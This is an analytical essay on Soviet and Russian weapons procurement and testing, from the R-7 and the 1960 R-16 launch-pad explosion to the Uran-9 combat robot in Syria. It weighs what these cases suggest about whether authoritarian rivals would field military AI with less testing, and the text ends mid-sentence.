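# Soviet and Russian rushed weapons programmes, from the R-16 explosion to the Uran-9 robot, and what they suggest about military AI testing

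## How Soviet and Russian weapons are ordered, tested and accepted

On 24 October 1960 an R-16, a Soviet intercontinental missile that its managers were rushing towards a first launch, exploded on its pad in Kazakhstan. The explosion killed at least 78 people, or 92 according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces. In April 2018 a Russian military researcher reported that the Uran-9, a remotely steered combat robot the size of a small tank, had performed badly in Syria. Both cases bear on whether authoritarian rivals of the United States would field weapons that use artificial intelligence with less testing than Washington and its allies. Authoritarian rivals here means states such as Russia and China that compete with the United States militarily and have neither competitive elections nor a free press.

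To tell whether a weapons programme was rushed, we need to know the normal procedure. Irvine (1991) described it step by step in a study of Soviet procurement for the US Naval Weapons Center, based on open sources. The state standards he relied on date from 1968 and later, so his account fits the last two Soviet decades better than 1960. For the earlier years there are documents from the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile.

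### The decree and the chief designer

The requirements for a new Soviet weapon were negotiated among the ministries that built weapons, the research institutes, the design bureaus and officers from a service's armaments directorate. They traded performance against cost until they had a final statement of requirements, the tactical-technical instruction (TTZ), which test officers later used to judge the weapon. The military then usually gave the same assignment to two or three design bureaus. In each, the chief designer, who headed the bureau and was responsible for the weapon's development, wrote a proposal with a few senior colleagues, usually within six weeks. A panel from the military, the ministry and the institutes chose one or more of the proposals.

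Decrees set the deadlines for Soviet weapons projects. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND study (Alexander, 1982), describes the role of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms work across the ministries. The lead design organisation drafted a decree listing the participants, tasks, funding and timetable, and the commission's approval made it legally binding on everyone involved. Formally, the designer proposed his own deadline, but he may not have chosen it freely, since a bureau that wanted the work had reason to offer a date the leadership would like.

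The R-7 missed its planned date for flight tests by about two years. Asif Siddiqi's *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program* traces the formal start of the work to 13 February 1953, when Stalin signed a decree that put the designer Sergei Korolev's institute in the lead. A 1953 decree of the Soviet government, *On the Plan of Scientific-Research Work on Long-Range Missiles in 1953-1955*, called for a two-stage ballistic missile with a range of at least 8,000 kilometres. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the government scheduled seven experimental rockets for the first quarter of 1955 and flight tests for the same year. It ordered the R-7 itself only on 20 May 1954, according to the Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*. The missile first flew in May 1957.

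Officials could also speed up a project lawfully. Early in the design work, they gave each project one of three priorities. The highest, which they kept for a few exceptional cases, put the project into an "accelerated" mode with the shortest possible development time. An ordinary project took six to twelve years. As Irvine describes it, priority meant first claim on resources such as wind tunnels, materials and computer time, which is different from leaving out trials.

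The usual process was cautious. Designers had to work from handbooks of proven technology, and once the military had accepted a technical design, they needed high-level permission to add anything new. Alexander considers risk control one of the system's prominent features. But Irvine notes that weapons that were "new in principle", such as intercontinental missiles, had a separate track with fewer constraints. The caution of Soviet tank design is therefore weak evidence of how missile developers behaved.

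### Trials and the State Commission

Testing came in two rounds. In the factory trials, people from the design bureau, the plant and the military customer tested a pilot model against the TTZ, and the engineers changed their drawings as faults came up. The bureau then built a small lot of improved prototypes for the state trials, which the military normally held on its own ranges. These trials were meant to show, as far as possible, how the weapon would perform in operational conditions. They covered everything in the TTZ as well as standard demands such as cold-weather operation and resistance to fungus.

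A State Commission ran the state trials. It was a temporary body of officers, officials and designers, formed for one weapon and chaired by an officer. When a weapon failed, the commission could reject the design, or it could ask the developer how long a repair would take and extend the schedule to match. Soviet documentation rules included numbers for a second, third and fourth experimental lot, which suggests that repeats were not unusual.

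The R-16's commission had eighteen members, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, signed the list. Nedelin chaired the commission. His deputies were the missile's chief designer Mikhail Yangel, the commander of the test range and a senior official for defence technology. Eight members were chief designers or their deputies, so they were partly judging their own work. In the United States, each service had an operational test agency separate from the developer, according to a Cold War comparison of procurement systems by the GAO, the congressional audit agency.

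In the Soviet system, the Defence Ministry bought weapons and other ministries made them. According to Alexander, the buyer had real authority, and a bureau that had accepted a project had to deliver what it had promised. But the separation was incomplete. The CIA described the deputy defence minister for armaments, the main coordinator of procurement, as closely tied to both military and industrial interests. General Vitaly Shabanov, who held the post at the time, was a former radioelectronics expert from industry. A strong buyer can protect an army from a maker who wants to pass off a bad weapon, but it offers little protection when the buyer is in a hurry.

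The commission set the launch date and could postpone it. On 3 October 1960 it scheduled the R-16 launch for 23 October. The range commander and the head of the responsible test directorate had to enforce safety rules at the pad, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, neither felt able to do so in front of Nedelin, their superior. Nedelin in turn answered to the political leadership, and he and Yangel hoped to present it with a successful launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

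A weapon that succeeded in the state trials could be accepted into service, the formal decision that it had passed its tests and could go to the forces. The commission certified the weapon as ready for production and sent its recommendation to the service, which decided separately whether to buy. Irvine thought it likely that a significant portion of the weapons that passed never reached series production, partly because rival prototypes were available. The military could therefore still reject a weapon at a late stage, and at less cost than a service that had paid for only one design.

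### Inspectors and bonuses

The Defence Ministry stationed officers and engineers in factories as military representatives (*voenpredy*). *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000), an archival study of how the military accepted industry's products, traces the post in its modern form to a statute of February 1930. Representatives answered only to the ministry. They monitored production, tested the finished weapons and accepted or rejected them. By 1940 there were 20,281 representatives and staff.

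Managers responded by setting up bonus funds for the representatives, usually tying the payments to the quantity they passed. The deputy head of the secret police reported this practice in August 1933. A 1934 statute banned rewards from industry. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, also forbade flats, furniture and cars, and a 1939 statute repeated the ban, which suggests that the earlier bans had not worked. For the post-war decades, Harrison and Simonov cite interviews about representatives who covered up defective tank turrets and submarine welds. All of them went to prison, but nobody knows how many others escaped notice. Harrison and Simonov conclude that the system worked, but not well, because it got the forces good weapons but with high costs and high rejection rates.

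Soviet plants earned bonuses for fulfilling the plan, and in civilian industry inspectors commonly relaxed their standards towards the end of the month, when results were due. According to one account, military representatives adjusted the books so that a plant that fell short one month and caught up the next kept its bonus for both, but other specialists deny that such collusion took place. Alexander found that in development work, some high-priority military contracts treated schedule overruns as serious infractions, while clients tolerated them on civilian projects. Missilery.info's *Intercontinental ballistic missile R-7 (8K71) / R-7A (8K74)* reports that work on the R-7 sped up sharply after a government resolution of 20 March 1956, and that the people bearing the workload received special pay and extra bonuses, which rewarded effort as much as punctuality. These accounts describe few,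 if any, comparable rewards for engineers or officers who delayed a test.

### The first R-7 launch

Two secret papers from 1957 show how the system dealt with a new missile and then with its failure. On 10 April, Korolev and Vasily Riabikov, who managed the missile programme on the industrial side, reported to Khrushchev on preparations (*Memorandum from V. M. Riabikov and S. P. Korolev*, 1957). The test commission had been at work since August 1956. Engineers had fired the whole missile on a test stand on 20 February, running the central rocket for its full 283 seconds but, as a precaution, the four side rockets for only 20 of their 115 seconds. On 30 March they ran everything for the full time at maximum thrust. The first flight missile had left the factory on 2 March, and crews at the range were already preparing it during the second firing. But the two men presented the firings as making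 flight tests possible. They named no launch day and wrote that they would report the date of readiness from the test site.

The launch was on 15 May. *Report of V. M. Riabikov, M. I. Nedelin, K. N. Rudnev* (Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues, 1957), sent to the Party's Central Committee the next day, says the flight was meant to check the launch equipment and the separation of the first and second stages. The missile flew close to its planned path for 70 seconds. Then faults on board disrupted the flight, and at 103 seconds an automatic emergency system shut the engines down. Searchers had found two of the missile's five parts 300 kilometres downrange and 10 kilometres to the left of the line of fire. The signatories gave no cause and would decide on the next launch only after about 20 kilometres of recording film had been analysed.

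This is a fairly straight account of a failure, written within a day by the men responsible for it, including Nedelin, who would later chair the R-16 commission. They put the good news first. They also did not state that the engines had stopped about twelve seconds short of the side rockets' full burn, so the planned separation was not tested, although a reader who knew the missile could work that out. They were candid only with a very small circle, since the report was top secret, and Russian editors first published it in 2010.

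### After 1991

Irvine's study appeared in September 1991, three months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Its foreword predicted change "of degree, rather than of kind" in how the country armed itself. The Central Committee, which had received Korolev's reports, disappeared, but much of the rest of the system looks similar. Alexander describes how the Soviet military kept its own research institutes so that it had technical expertise as a buyer. Andrei Anisimov, who criticised the Uran-9 in 2018, worked at an institute of that kind, the Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute.

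The salesmanship and the response to it look new. Bendett (2018) observes in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that Russian manufacturers, much like American ones, sometimes promote a product before it has been proven to withstand battlefield conditions. He says this is why the ministry set up bodies such as its Main Research and Testing Center of Robotics to write technical standards for uncrewed systems with industry and tell industry what soldiers need. The ministry also holds a yearly conference on robots in the armed forces. Anisimov presented his findings at a scientific conference in April 2018, and Bendett was discussing them in English by June, whereas the R-7 report took 53 years to come out.

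The other new element is testing in Syria, where the Russian military said it had tested nearly 200 types of weapons. War provides conditions that a test range cannot, such as real streets and an enemy whose actions the testers do not control. It is less clear where combat trials fit in the old sequence, since they can be an extra stage after the state trials or a substitute for trials that were never held. Bendett regards the Uran-9's deployment as a logical step in a long development and says the machine is still a test bed.

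*Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a survey of Russian military writing, cites a 2017 forecast in the Russian army's journal that robots would make up 30 per cent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. It also cites specialists who wrote in 2019 that only a human operator, working by remote control, could decide to open fire.

### What counts as a rushed programme

A programme is rushed if politics rather than readiness set its date, if its managers skipped test steps or ran them together, or if they accepted known faults to save time.

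Soviet decrees routinely carried dates, so a deadline alone does little to meet the first criterion. It matters more whether the date moved when the weapon was not ready, as the R-7's did by two years. Likewise, the 30 per cent target for robots is harmless unless testers give in to pressure to meet it. Parallel work was also normal. Soviet engineers usually developed manufacturing methods alongside the weapon, and the R-7 crews unpacked their missile while the stand firings were still going on. The second criterion applies when the result of one trial should have decided whether the next went ahead, and managers did not wait for it. The third applies only if someone had seen the fault beforehand and carried on, which excludes faults that investigators first discovered in the wreckage.

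None of the three criteria involves failure. Armed forces test weapons to find faults, so a first flight that reveals one is partly successful. Judging by the two 1957 papers, the R-7's first launch meets none of the criteria, although the missile came down in pieces. But managers wrote those papers for their superiors, and people in that position seldom admit to shortcuts. The R-16 programme would still have been rushed if the missile had flown perfectly on 24 October 1960.

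Counting failures can even mislead, because a force that tests often and keeps honest records will have more failures on file than one that tests little. Bendett writes that serious faults in the Uran-9 would not have been surprising if Syria had been its first trial, but that the ministry had already been testing the robot for some time and had released videos from a range. Whether its poor performance in Syria indicates haste depends on what those earlier trials covered and what the ministry did with the robot afterwards.

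## Four views of what the cases show

Several American analysts of military AI expect Russia or China to field unsafe systems. Some blame dictatorship, while others blame competition between states, which would push the United States into the same mistakes. Two other readings of the Russian and Chinese record are more forgiving. One is that their forces lose equipment in trials because that is how they find faults. The other is that rulers who guard their own power will be slow to hand decisions to machines.

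### Dictatorships hurry and hide their failures

This view has official backing in Washington. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI policy, set it out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. The commissioners thought Russia and China were likely to field AI systems that had "undergone less rigorous TEVV than comparable U.S. systems". TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

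The commissioners based their view mainly on a difference in published rules. A 2012 Pentagon directive required senior officials to approve any lethal autonomous weapon twice, when development began and again before it was fielded. It also required new tests if the way a weapon operated changed. Russia and China had published nothing like it, and the commissioners described the two countries' procedures as "secret, if they exist at all". But secrecy is weak evidence that procedures do not exist. The Soviet Union had an elaborate sequence of weapons trials that Western analysts were still piecing together from open sources in 1991.

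The commissioners also claimed that Russia had "historically demonstrated a willingness to deploy risky and under-tested weapon systems", and mentioned its poorly performing ground robots in Syria. Their only source for the sentence was a June 2020 Forbes article about Russian robot tanks learning to understand human speech. Historical evidence for the claim therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the R-16 case.

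In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley (2023) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explain why a dictatorship would be careless. They write about China, though they begin with Chernobyl. Chinese censors suppress news of accidents, so the public cannot demand safer practice, and business owners who seldom answer for their mistakes take more chances. They call this "disaster amnesia". Officials also protect their careers by keeping bad news from their superiors. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health measures to prevent a repeat, but still took weeks to acknowledge that Covid-19 passed between people. Drexel and Kelley conclude that "the most acute risks of catastrophe stem from authoritarian states".

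Covid-19 is their best example, because the failure recurred after the government had identified it and paid to correct it. But most of their examples are civilian, including toothpaste, infant formula, a train collision and gene editing. Unlike a provincial official, an army may have to fight with the weapon it tests, which gives it an added reason to learn from accidents. They also cite a survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans, but this is weak evidence about the officers who run trials. Their claim that ambitious challengers take more risks than established leaders also implies that a democracy that had fallen behind would cut corners.

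Drexel repeated the claim with another colleague, Caleb Withers, in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which warns of an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China. They also list competition between companies and between states among the conditions that make AI less safe, so they do not treat the regime as the only cause. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that people working on AI in China had markedly changed how they viewed and discussed its safety over the previous two years. Whether the change reached the armed forces is a separate question.

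Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) studied the R-16 explosion in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, using interviews, earlier literature and a chronology of events. They began with the hypothesis that cultural and political values had caused a systemic flaw in safety management, and concluded that cultural and political influences were primary causes of the accident. A study of one accident cannot show that a state with different politics would have avoided it. They also thought the resulting approach to safety continued to threaten aerospace work in the USSR "and other space-faring countries", which makes it harder to blame the Soviet system alone.

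If dictatorship is the cause, managers in Russia and China would cut short trials of AI weapons before the weapons reach the forces, and engineers who know of faults would keep quiet. Accidents would recur because the people who could prevent them would not hear about earlier ones. This is hard to check because a government that is good at hiding accidents leaves few traces of them, so a clean public record fits the theory about as well as a bad one. Outsiders depend on leaks and admissions such as Anisimov's report on the Uran-9.

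### Rivalry makes any government hurry

The weekly magazine *Ogonyok* carried the first account of the R-16 explosion in the official Soviet media in 1989. It blamed the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*, and said workers had flouted safety rules in their haste. The article appeared just as the Soviet Union gave up on the second of two lost Mars probes, which had cost $480 million, and some citizens were calling for cuts in research spending. Readers may therefore have been more receptive to a story about the harm done by racing. The account is also compatible with blaming dictatorship, because a race can explain why the managers were in a hurry but not why nobody at the pad stopped them.

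Paul Scharre, a senior figure at CNAS, thinks that leaders who believe they are in an AI race may cut testing in order to field a system first, which he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denies that states are in an arms race in the usual sense, with military spending growing by more than 10 per cent a year. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called the contest an "adoption competition", won by the organisation that learns to use the technology.

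His argument starts with the observation that armed forces expect some deaths in training and development. Between 2006 and 2020 more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds made up nearly 32 per cent of deaths in service. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, so managers have no firm figure to weigh against their wish for the weapon, and an institution under pressure can persuade itself that the danger is small. Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, makes the risk harder to judge because engineers lack settled methods for verifying it. If commanders also believe that a rival is about to field something similar, they become more willing to accept the risk, especially in wartime.

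Scharre supports this with American programmes. The managers of the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight. These cases are good evidence that democracies skip tests, but much weaker evidence about rivalry. The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and the crash came in April 2000, when the United States had no competitor of the Soviet Union's size.

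The part about rivalry rests more on theory. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both. Each knows that if it holds back, the other may gain the benefits of going first. The model is meant to show how far the states will cut corners, given factors such as how much performance they must give up for safety and which of them is ahead. The incentive exists even if neither state is a dictatorship. Writers at Lawfare, which covers law and national security, add that racing ahead may not even produce a lasting lead, since competitors copy and reverse-engineer what the leader builds.

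Scharre calls it "undoubtedly true" that Russia and China are less concerned about ethics, safety and international law than the United States, and he notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. He disagrees with Drexel and Kelley partly about remedies. They want to restrict the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China and to watch advanced laboratories abroad for accidents. He puts the Pentagon's own testing first, and cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found it "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". He also wants officials to stop talking about an arms race, because such talk may encourage other states to hurry.

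The two arguments are connected, because believing that a rival is reckless can itself cause haste. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines were faster, even if they decided badly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies of using a supposed arms race to replace established safety methods with looser ones. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at a Beijing university, calls the definition of AI risk "a new arena for international competition". American warnings about Chinese testing and Chinese complaints about those warnings may both be part of that competition.

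Recent diplomacy gives the rivalry argument some support. In December 2025 the United States and Russia both opposed two UN resolutions calling for more scrutiny of military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The REAIM summit on responsible military AI then produced a non-binding text that called for risk assessments and robust testing. Only 35 of 85 countries signed it, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports, and Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* says that the United States and China both abstained. At the 2024 summit the United States had signed and China had not. The United States was a democracy both times, although its administration had changed. However, a government that refuses to sign a declaration about testing can still test its weapons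 thoroughly.

If rivalry causes rushed testing, Washington, Moscow and Beijing would all test less when their leaders believe a rival is close to fielding a weapon, and more once the fear passes. A dictatorship under no outside pressure would test about as carefully as any other government. Slow procurement would not prevent rushing. The F-35 took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, and its managers still rushed one of the steps.

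### Losses as the price of finding faults

Nobody gets a complicated weapon right at the first attempt. A force can look for the faults on paper, on a range or in a war. On the favourable reading, the Soviet and Russian system flies or drives weapons early, accepts that some will be wrecked, and fixes the faults. Soviet procedures allowed for this, since a State Commission could extend its schedule for repairs. Scharre, from a different position, makes the same general point about American programmes, saying that engineers test new technology because they are "flying in the dark".

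Bendett holds something close to this view about robots. He wrote in 2018 that before Russia fielded ground combat robots in large numbers, its military would put them "through rigorous testing" to see whether they could cope with a real battlefield. He thought that Anisimov's criticism of the Uran-9, if true, might show the Defence Ministry's attitude to its manufacturers. The robot had been advertised for two years as far more capable than it proved to be, and one of the ministry's own researchers had listed its faults. Bendett also expected the designers of other Russian robots to learn from the Uran-9, since their machines were still being tested on well-managed ranges.

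He also supplies much of the case against the favourable reading. He wrote that so many failures at once pointed to much larger problems with Russian combat robots. At about the time Anisimov was listing faults, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said serial production of such robots might start that year. If Shoigu meant the Uran-9, the trial in Syria had little effect on whether it would be produced.

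It is harder to find anyone who holds the favourable view of Soviet missiles and aircraft. Alexander and Irvine describe a system that could learn from its trials, but neither argues that the losses were worth it or that designers always fixed the faults they found. Scharre's remark about submarines counts against the favourable view, since a navy that fixed its faults as it went should not have had a much worse record than its competitor over decades.

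Applied to AI, this reading suggests that Russia would send prototypes to war early and lose many of them. It would then withdraw them or limit them to jobs they could do, such as attacking fixed, well-defended positions, as Anisimov proposed for robots. Formal acceptance into service would come late. The number of wrecks would make the force look reckless, so a better measure is whether the next version has the same faults. Because the machines are uncrewed, this method is less dangerous for the side doing the testing than it was with missiles, but not for civilians in the town where the trial takes place.

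### Rulers who will not hand over the decision

The fourth argument is easier to piece together from several authors than to find complete in one. A ruler who does not face elections depends on controlling his subordinates, above all the armed ones. A weapon that picks its own targets poses a similar problem of control, because nobody can fully predict what it will do. Such a ruler can therefore be expected to insist on human orders at every step, whatever the engineers promise. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* makes a more general version of the argument, tracing China's technological path partly to "an authoritarian state's need to maintain control". The Russian specialists' 2019 statement that only a human operator could decide to open fire also fits, though they may simply have doubted the machines.

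In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gives a different explanation of when states will hold back. He argues that a state confident of its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate has more reason to take them. He mentions regime type only as a further factor that could matter. By this reasoning, two dictatorships with different arsenals could behave differently, and a democracy unsure of its ability to retaliate might take more risk than a dictatorship confident of its own. Horowitz also says that evidence about how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems is at best only starting to emerge.

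Horowitz expects trust in a technology to change over time. In an early period of hype, users overrate it and become less likely to look for errors. Later it may improve faster than its reputation, so people trust it less than they should. If he is right, a ruler's early caution or enthusiasm about AI may not last.

The Soviet Union is evidence against the view that dictators will keep machines out of decisions. It built Perimeter, a system for ensuring retaliation if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership. Horowitz reports that, on most accounts, if the system detected an attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but the leaders who ordered it were automating part of the chain of command because they feared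 losing control of it. NSCAI's commissioners wrote in an endnote that leaders may delegate nuclear launch to machines if they trust machines more than people to carry out orders. A ruler who worries about mutiny could want combat robots for the same reason. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) warns that AI distorts decision-making and makes dictators more dangerous, which assumes that dictators will use it in their decisions.

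China's statements on nuclear weapons partly fit the idea of cautious rulers. In 2021 NSCAI reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to promise that only humans would authorise a nuclear launch. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But Britain, France and the United States have made similar commitments, so such promises do not distinguish dictatorships from democracies.

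Outside the nuclear field, the hard choice is between control and speed. Scharre, citing work by Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, notes that some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. A ruler who cared most about control would accept the slower weapon. He would field autonomous weapons late and test hardest for obedience, checking whether the machine stops when told to and whether an enemy or a disloyal officer could take it over. He might care less about other trials, such as whether an obedient robot can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

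### Where the views part

An errant electrical command set off the R-16 explosion, but the dispute is about why so many people were standing near a fuelled missile. If the officers responsible for safety could not contradict Nedelin, the Soviet chain of command bears much of the blame. If Moscow would have waited had it not felt behind the Americans, rivalry with the United States does. The managers hoped for a success before the anniversary of the Revolution, a domestic occasion, but that leaves open why they wanted the missile so soon.

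The Soviet public got no official account of the R-16 explosion until 1989. The argument about dictatorship depends more on whether designers and range officers knew what had happened, because they could repeat the mistake. If they knew and changed their procedures, the Soviet Union fixed the problem despite hiding it, and the link that Drexel and Kelley draw between censorship and repeated accidents would be weaker for weapons than for trains.

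Later programmes can help show whether the regime or rivalry led to shortcuts. Rivalry would be the more likely cause if shortcuts came and went with the competition, and the regime if they continued whether competition was strong or weak. Supporting the favourable reading of Soviet testing requires evidence that faults found in trials did not recur.

The ministry's response to Anisimov's report on the Uran-9 is more informative than the faults he listed. It could have sent the robot back for redesign, limited its use, or accepted it as it was. The case is also evidence against the idea that authoritarian armies distrust autonomous machines, because Anisimov named the low autonomy of current robots as a shortcoming and wanted later ones to operate on their own when needed.

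The Soviet record alone cannot separate the effects of dictatorship from those of rivalry, because the Soviet Union was a dictatorship competing with the United States throughout the Cold War. Separating them requires cases in which only one was present. The V-22 is not such a case, because it was rushed in a democracy without a strong rival, but it suggests that budgets and careers can cause haste by themselves.

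Even a firm answer about missiles might not carry over to AI. A missile usually fails in front of witnesses, but faulty software can run for a long time before it meets the input that exposes the fault. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system already in use falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Missiles are also only one possible precedent. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that AI has parallels with the industrial revolutions, the nuclear age, the space race and the early internet, and that one could choose among their lessons. Private companies make most of the investment in AI, so armies may learn about some of its faults from civilian users, which the R-16 did not have.

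## What caused the R-16 explosion

### Why the Soviet leadership wanted the missile

The R-7 could reach the United States, but it was a poor weapon. A crew needed more than 20 hours to prepare one for launch, according to O. S. Boltenko, a veteran of the Soviet launch range who wrote about the accident for the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute. It also depended on a network of ground control stations. Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, a summary of Khrushchev's memoirs, reports that he worried an enemy could destroy the missile before it left its large, conspicuous pad.

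The R-16 was supposed to solve these problems. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile*, it was more compact, carried its own guidance and used propellants that could stay in the tanks for a long time. Crews could therefore keep it ready to fire, and later house it in underground silos. The government had first approved the project in December 1956. For Yangel, success would also end Korolev's monopoly on intercontinental missiles. Days before the planned launch, Khrushchev boasted at the United Nations that the Soviet Union was turning out strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". Siddiqi points out in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history published by NASA, that this was untrue of intercontinental missiles.

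The R-16's fuel was unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine, and Boltenko gives the oxidiser, the chemical that supplies oxygen for burning, as nitrogen tetroxide. The two liquids ignite on contact. This suits a weapon because the engine needs no igniter, but it also means a leak can start a fire without a spark. Both liquids are poisonous and corrode seals. Until shortly before launch, membranes held them in the tanks and kept them out of the lines to the engines. The crew then opened the membranes with small explosive charges, and after that only valves kept the fuel and oxidiser apart.

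### Four weeks at the range

In September 1960 Yangel sent the first missile to the test range at Tyuratam, later known as Baikonur, with many technical problems still unsolved. Testing began on 26 September. According to RussianSpaceWeb, veterans of the range later agreed that the missile had given trouble from the first day. Boltenko writes that military and civilian testers worked from morning until late at night and factory workers modified the missile overnight. Nedelin personally reported to Khrushchev on the preparations every day.

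Most of the trouble was in the flight control system, a new design from a Kharkiv bureau headed by Boris Konoplev. On 20 October the engineers declared the checks in the processing building complete. The next morning crews took the missile to its pad at Site 41, where further checks went smoothly.

A rough comparison with the R-7 shows how short the R-16's schedule was. The first R-7 to fly left its factory more than ten weeks before its launch, while the R-16 had four weeks between the start of testing at the range and its planned launch. The R-7 was the first missile of its kind, so it may have needed longer. But the R-16 also had a new control system, a new launch site and propellants that were new for a missile of its range.

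### The wrong membranes

On 23 October the crew fuelled the missile for a launch at seven that evening. Under the safety rules, everyone without a task at the pad should have left. About 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. The crew soon found propellant leaking at 142 to 145 drops a minute. The technical managers called this acceptable as long as somebody contained it, and gave the job to soldiers from a chemical unit.

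At about six o'clock the operators began to open the membranes. According to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's account, they planned to open the oxidiser lines of both stages first, because this was less likely to start a fire, and then the fuel lines after checking that nothing leaked. They had no instrument to show whether a membrane had opened, so the men responsible for the engines climbed into the dark tail compartment of the first stage, the lower part of the missile, and listened for the membranes opening.

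The first command should have opened the oxidiser membranes in the second stage, so the men listened for a noise above them, but it came from their own compartment. Then they saw a flash beside one of the first-stage engines and smelt burnt powder. They used a lamp and found that the membranes on the first stage's fuel line had opened instead. Explosive charges on the valves of one first-stage engine had also gone off, although nobody had sent a command to fire them.

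Engineers blamed the membrane error on the launch control panel, whose electrical circuits had design and manufacturing flaws. Late that evening they found that the valve charges had fired because of a short circuit in the first stage's power distribution unit, where the insulation on a wire had melted. This unit was separate from the current distributor, which sent commands to the missile's systems in a fixed order and would start the fire the next day. Within a few minutes, the fuelled missile had carried out one command wrongly and fired the valve charges without a command.

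Siddiqi gives a simpler reason for postponing the launch, a major propellant leak. A top secret CIA report from 1965 confirms at least that the attempt ran over two days, describing a prolonged and unsuccessful effort to launch an intercontinental missile on 23 and 24 October. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* suggests that the CIA most likely knew this from intercepted communications.

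### Why the managers kept the missile on the pad

The R-16's long storage life made it attractive, but once this missile's membranes had opened, the managers had little time. According to RussianSpaceWeb, it could stand fuelled on the pad for no more than two days. Boltenko gives about 24 hours before the propellants would ruin the seals and gaskets.

The obvious alternative was to drain the missile, but nobody had written a procedure for that. The corrosive propellants would also have made the missile unusable until workers at the factory had stripped the engines and replaced all the seals. Preparing another missile would have taken at least a month, and the anniversary of the Revolution was fifteen days away. Draining the missile would certainly have meant missing the anniversary, but the managers might still launch in time if they repaired it where it stood.

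Witnesses disagree about who chose to repair the missile without draining it. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, claimed that his team proposed draining and removing the missile but their superiors refused. In some reports, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also blames Nedelin for refusing to drain the missile when workers suggested it. In Boltenko's version, however, the technical managers proposed replacing the fired charges on the pad while the tanks were full, and the military agreed and moved the launch to seven in the evening on 24 October.

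In Gerchik's version, Marshal Nedelin overruled the cautious people, whereas in Boltenko's the engineers offered him the dangerous option. Both men could be partly right, since Yangel was the technical manager as well as Nedelin's deputy on the State Commission. But Gerchik was responsible for safety at the range and had a reason to remember objecting, while Boltenko first arrived there in 1964 and had to rely on what others told him. It is fairly clear that someone suggested draining the rocket and that the commission decided against it.

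The case for repair had some merit. Draining the missile without a tested procedure would also have put a crew at risk, though probably a small one and for a limited time. Nedelin had a point that soldiers in a war would have to deal with faults on fuelled missiles. But he was applying the standards of a finished weapon to a prototype whose first launch was meant to show whether it worked.

### Resetting the current distributor

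Accounts differ on whether crews worked through the night. By the morning of 24 October, the engineers no longer trusted the panel that had opened the wrong membranes, so they decided to open the remaining ones by hand, using separate power sources. They opened the second stage's membranes about an hour before the scheduled launch. After that, only one valve kept the propellants out of the second-stage engine.

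The current distributor moved through a series of positions and issued a command at each one. Earlier tests had left it in its post-launch position, and someone had to return it to zero. On the way back it could issue commands again. These commands would have had no effect if there had been no power on board.

Boltenko and RussianSpaceWeb disagree about why the reset happened so late. According to Boltenko, the State Commission scheduled it at its last meeting, on the afternoon of 24 October. After hearing reports on the faulty panel, the commission ordered the crew to reset the distributor from a special console thirty minutes before launch, to prevent more false commands. The members overlooked that the crew would already have connected the onboard batteries, which they did an hour before launch, and that earlier steps had removed all the locks that stopped the second-stage engine from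 starting.

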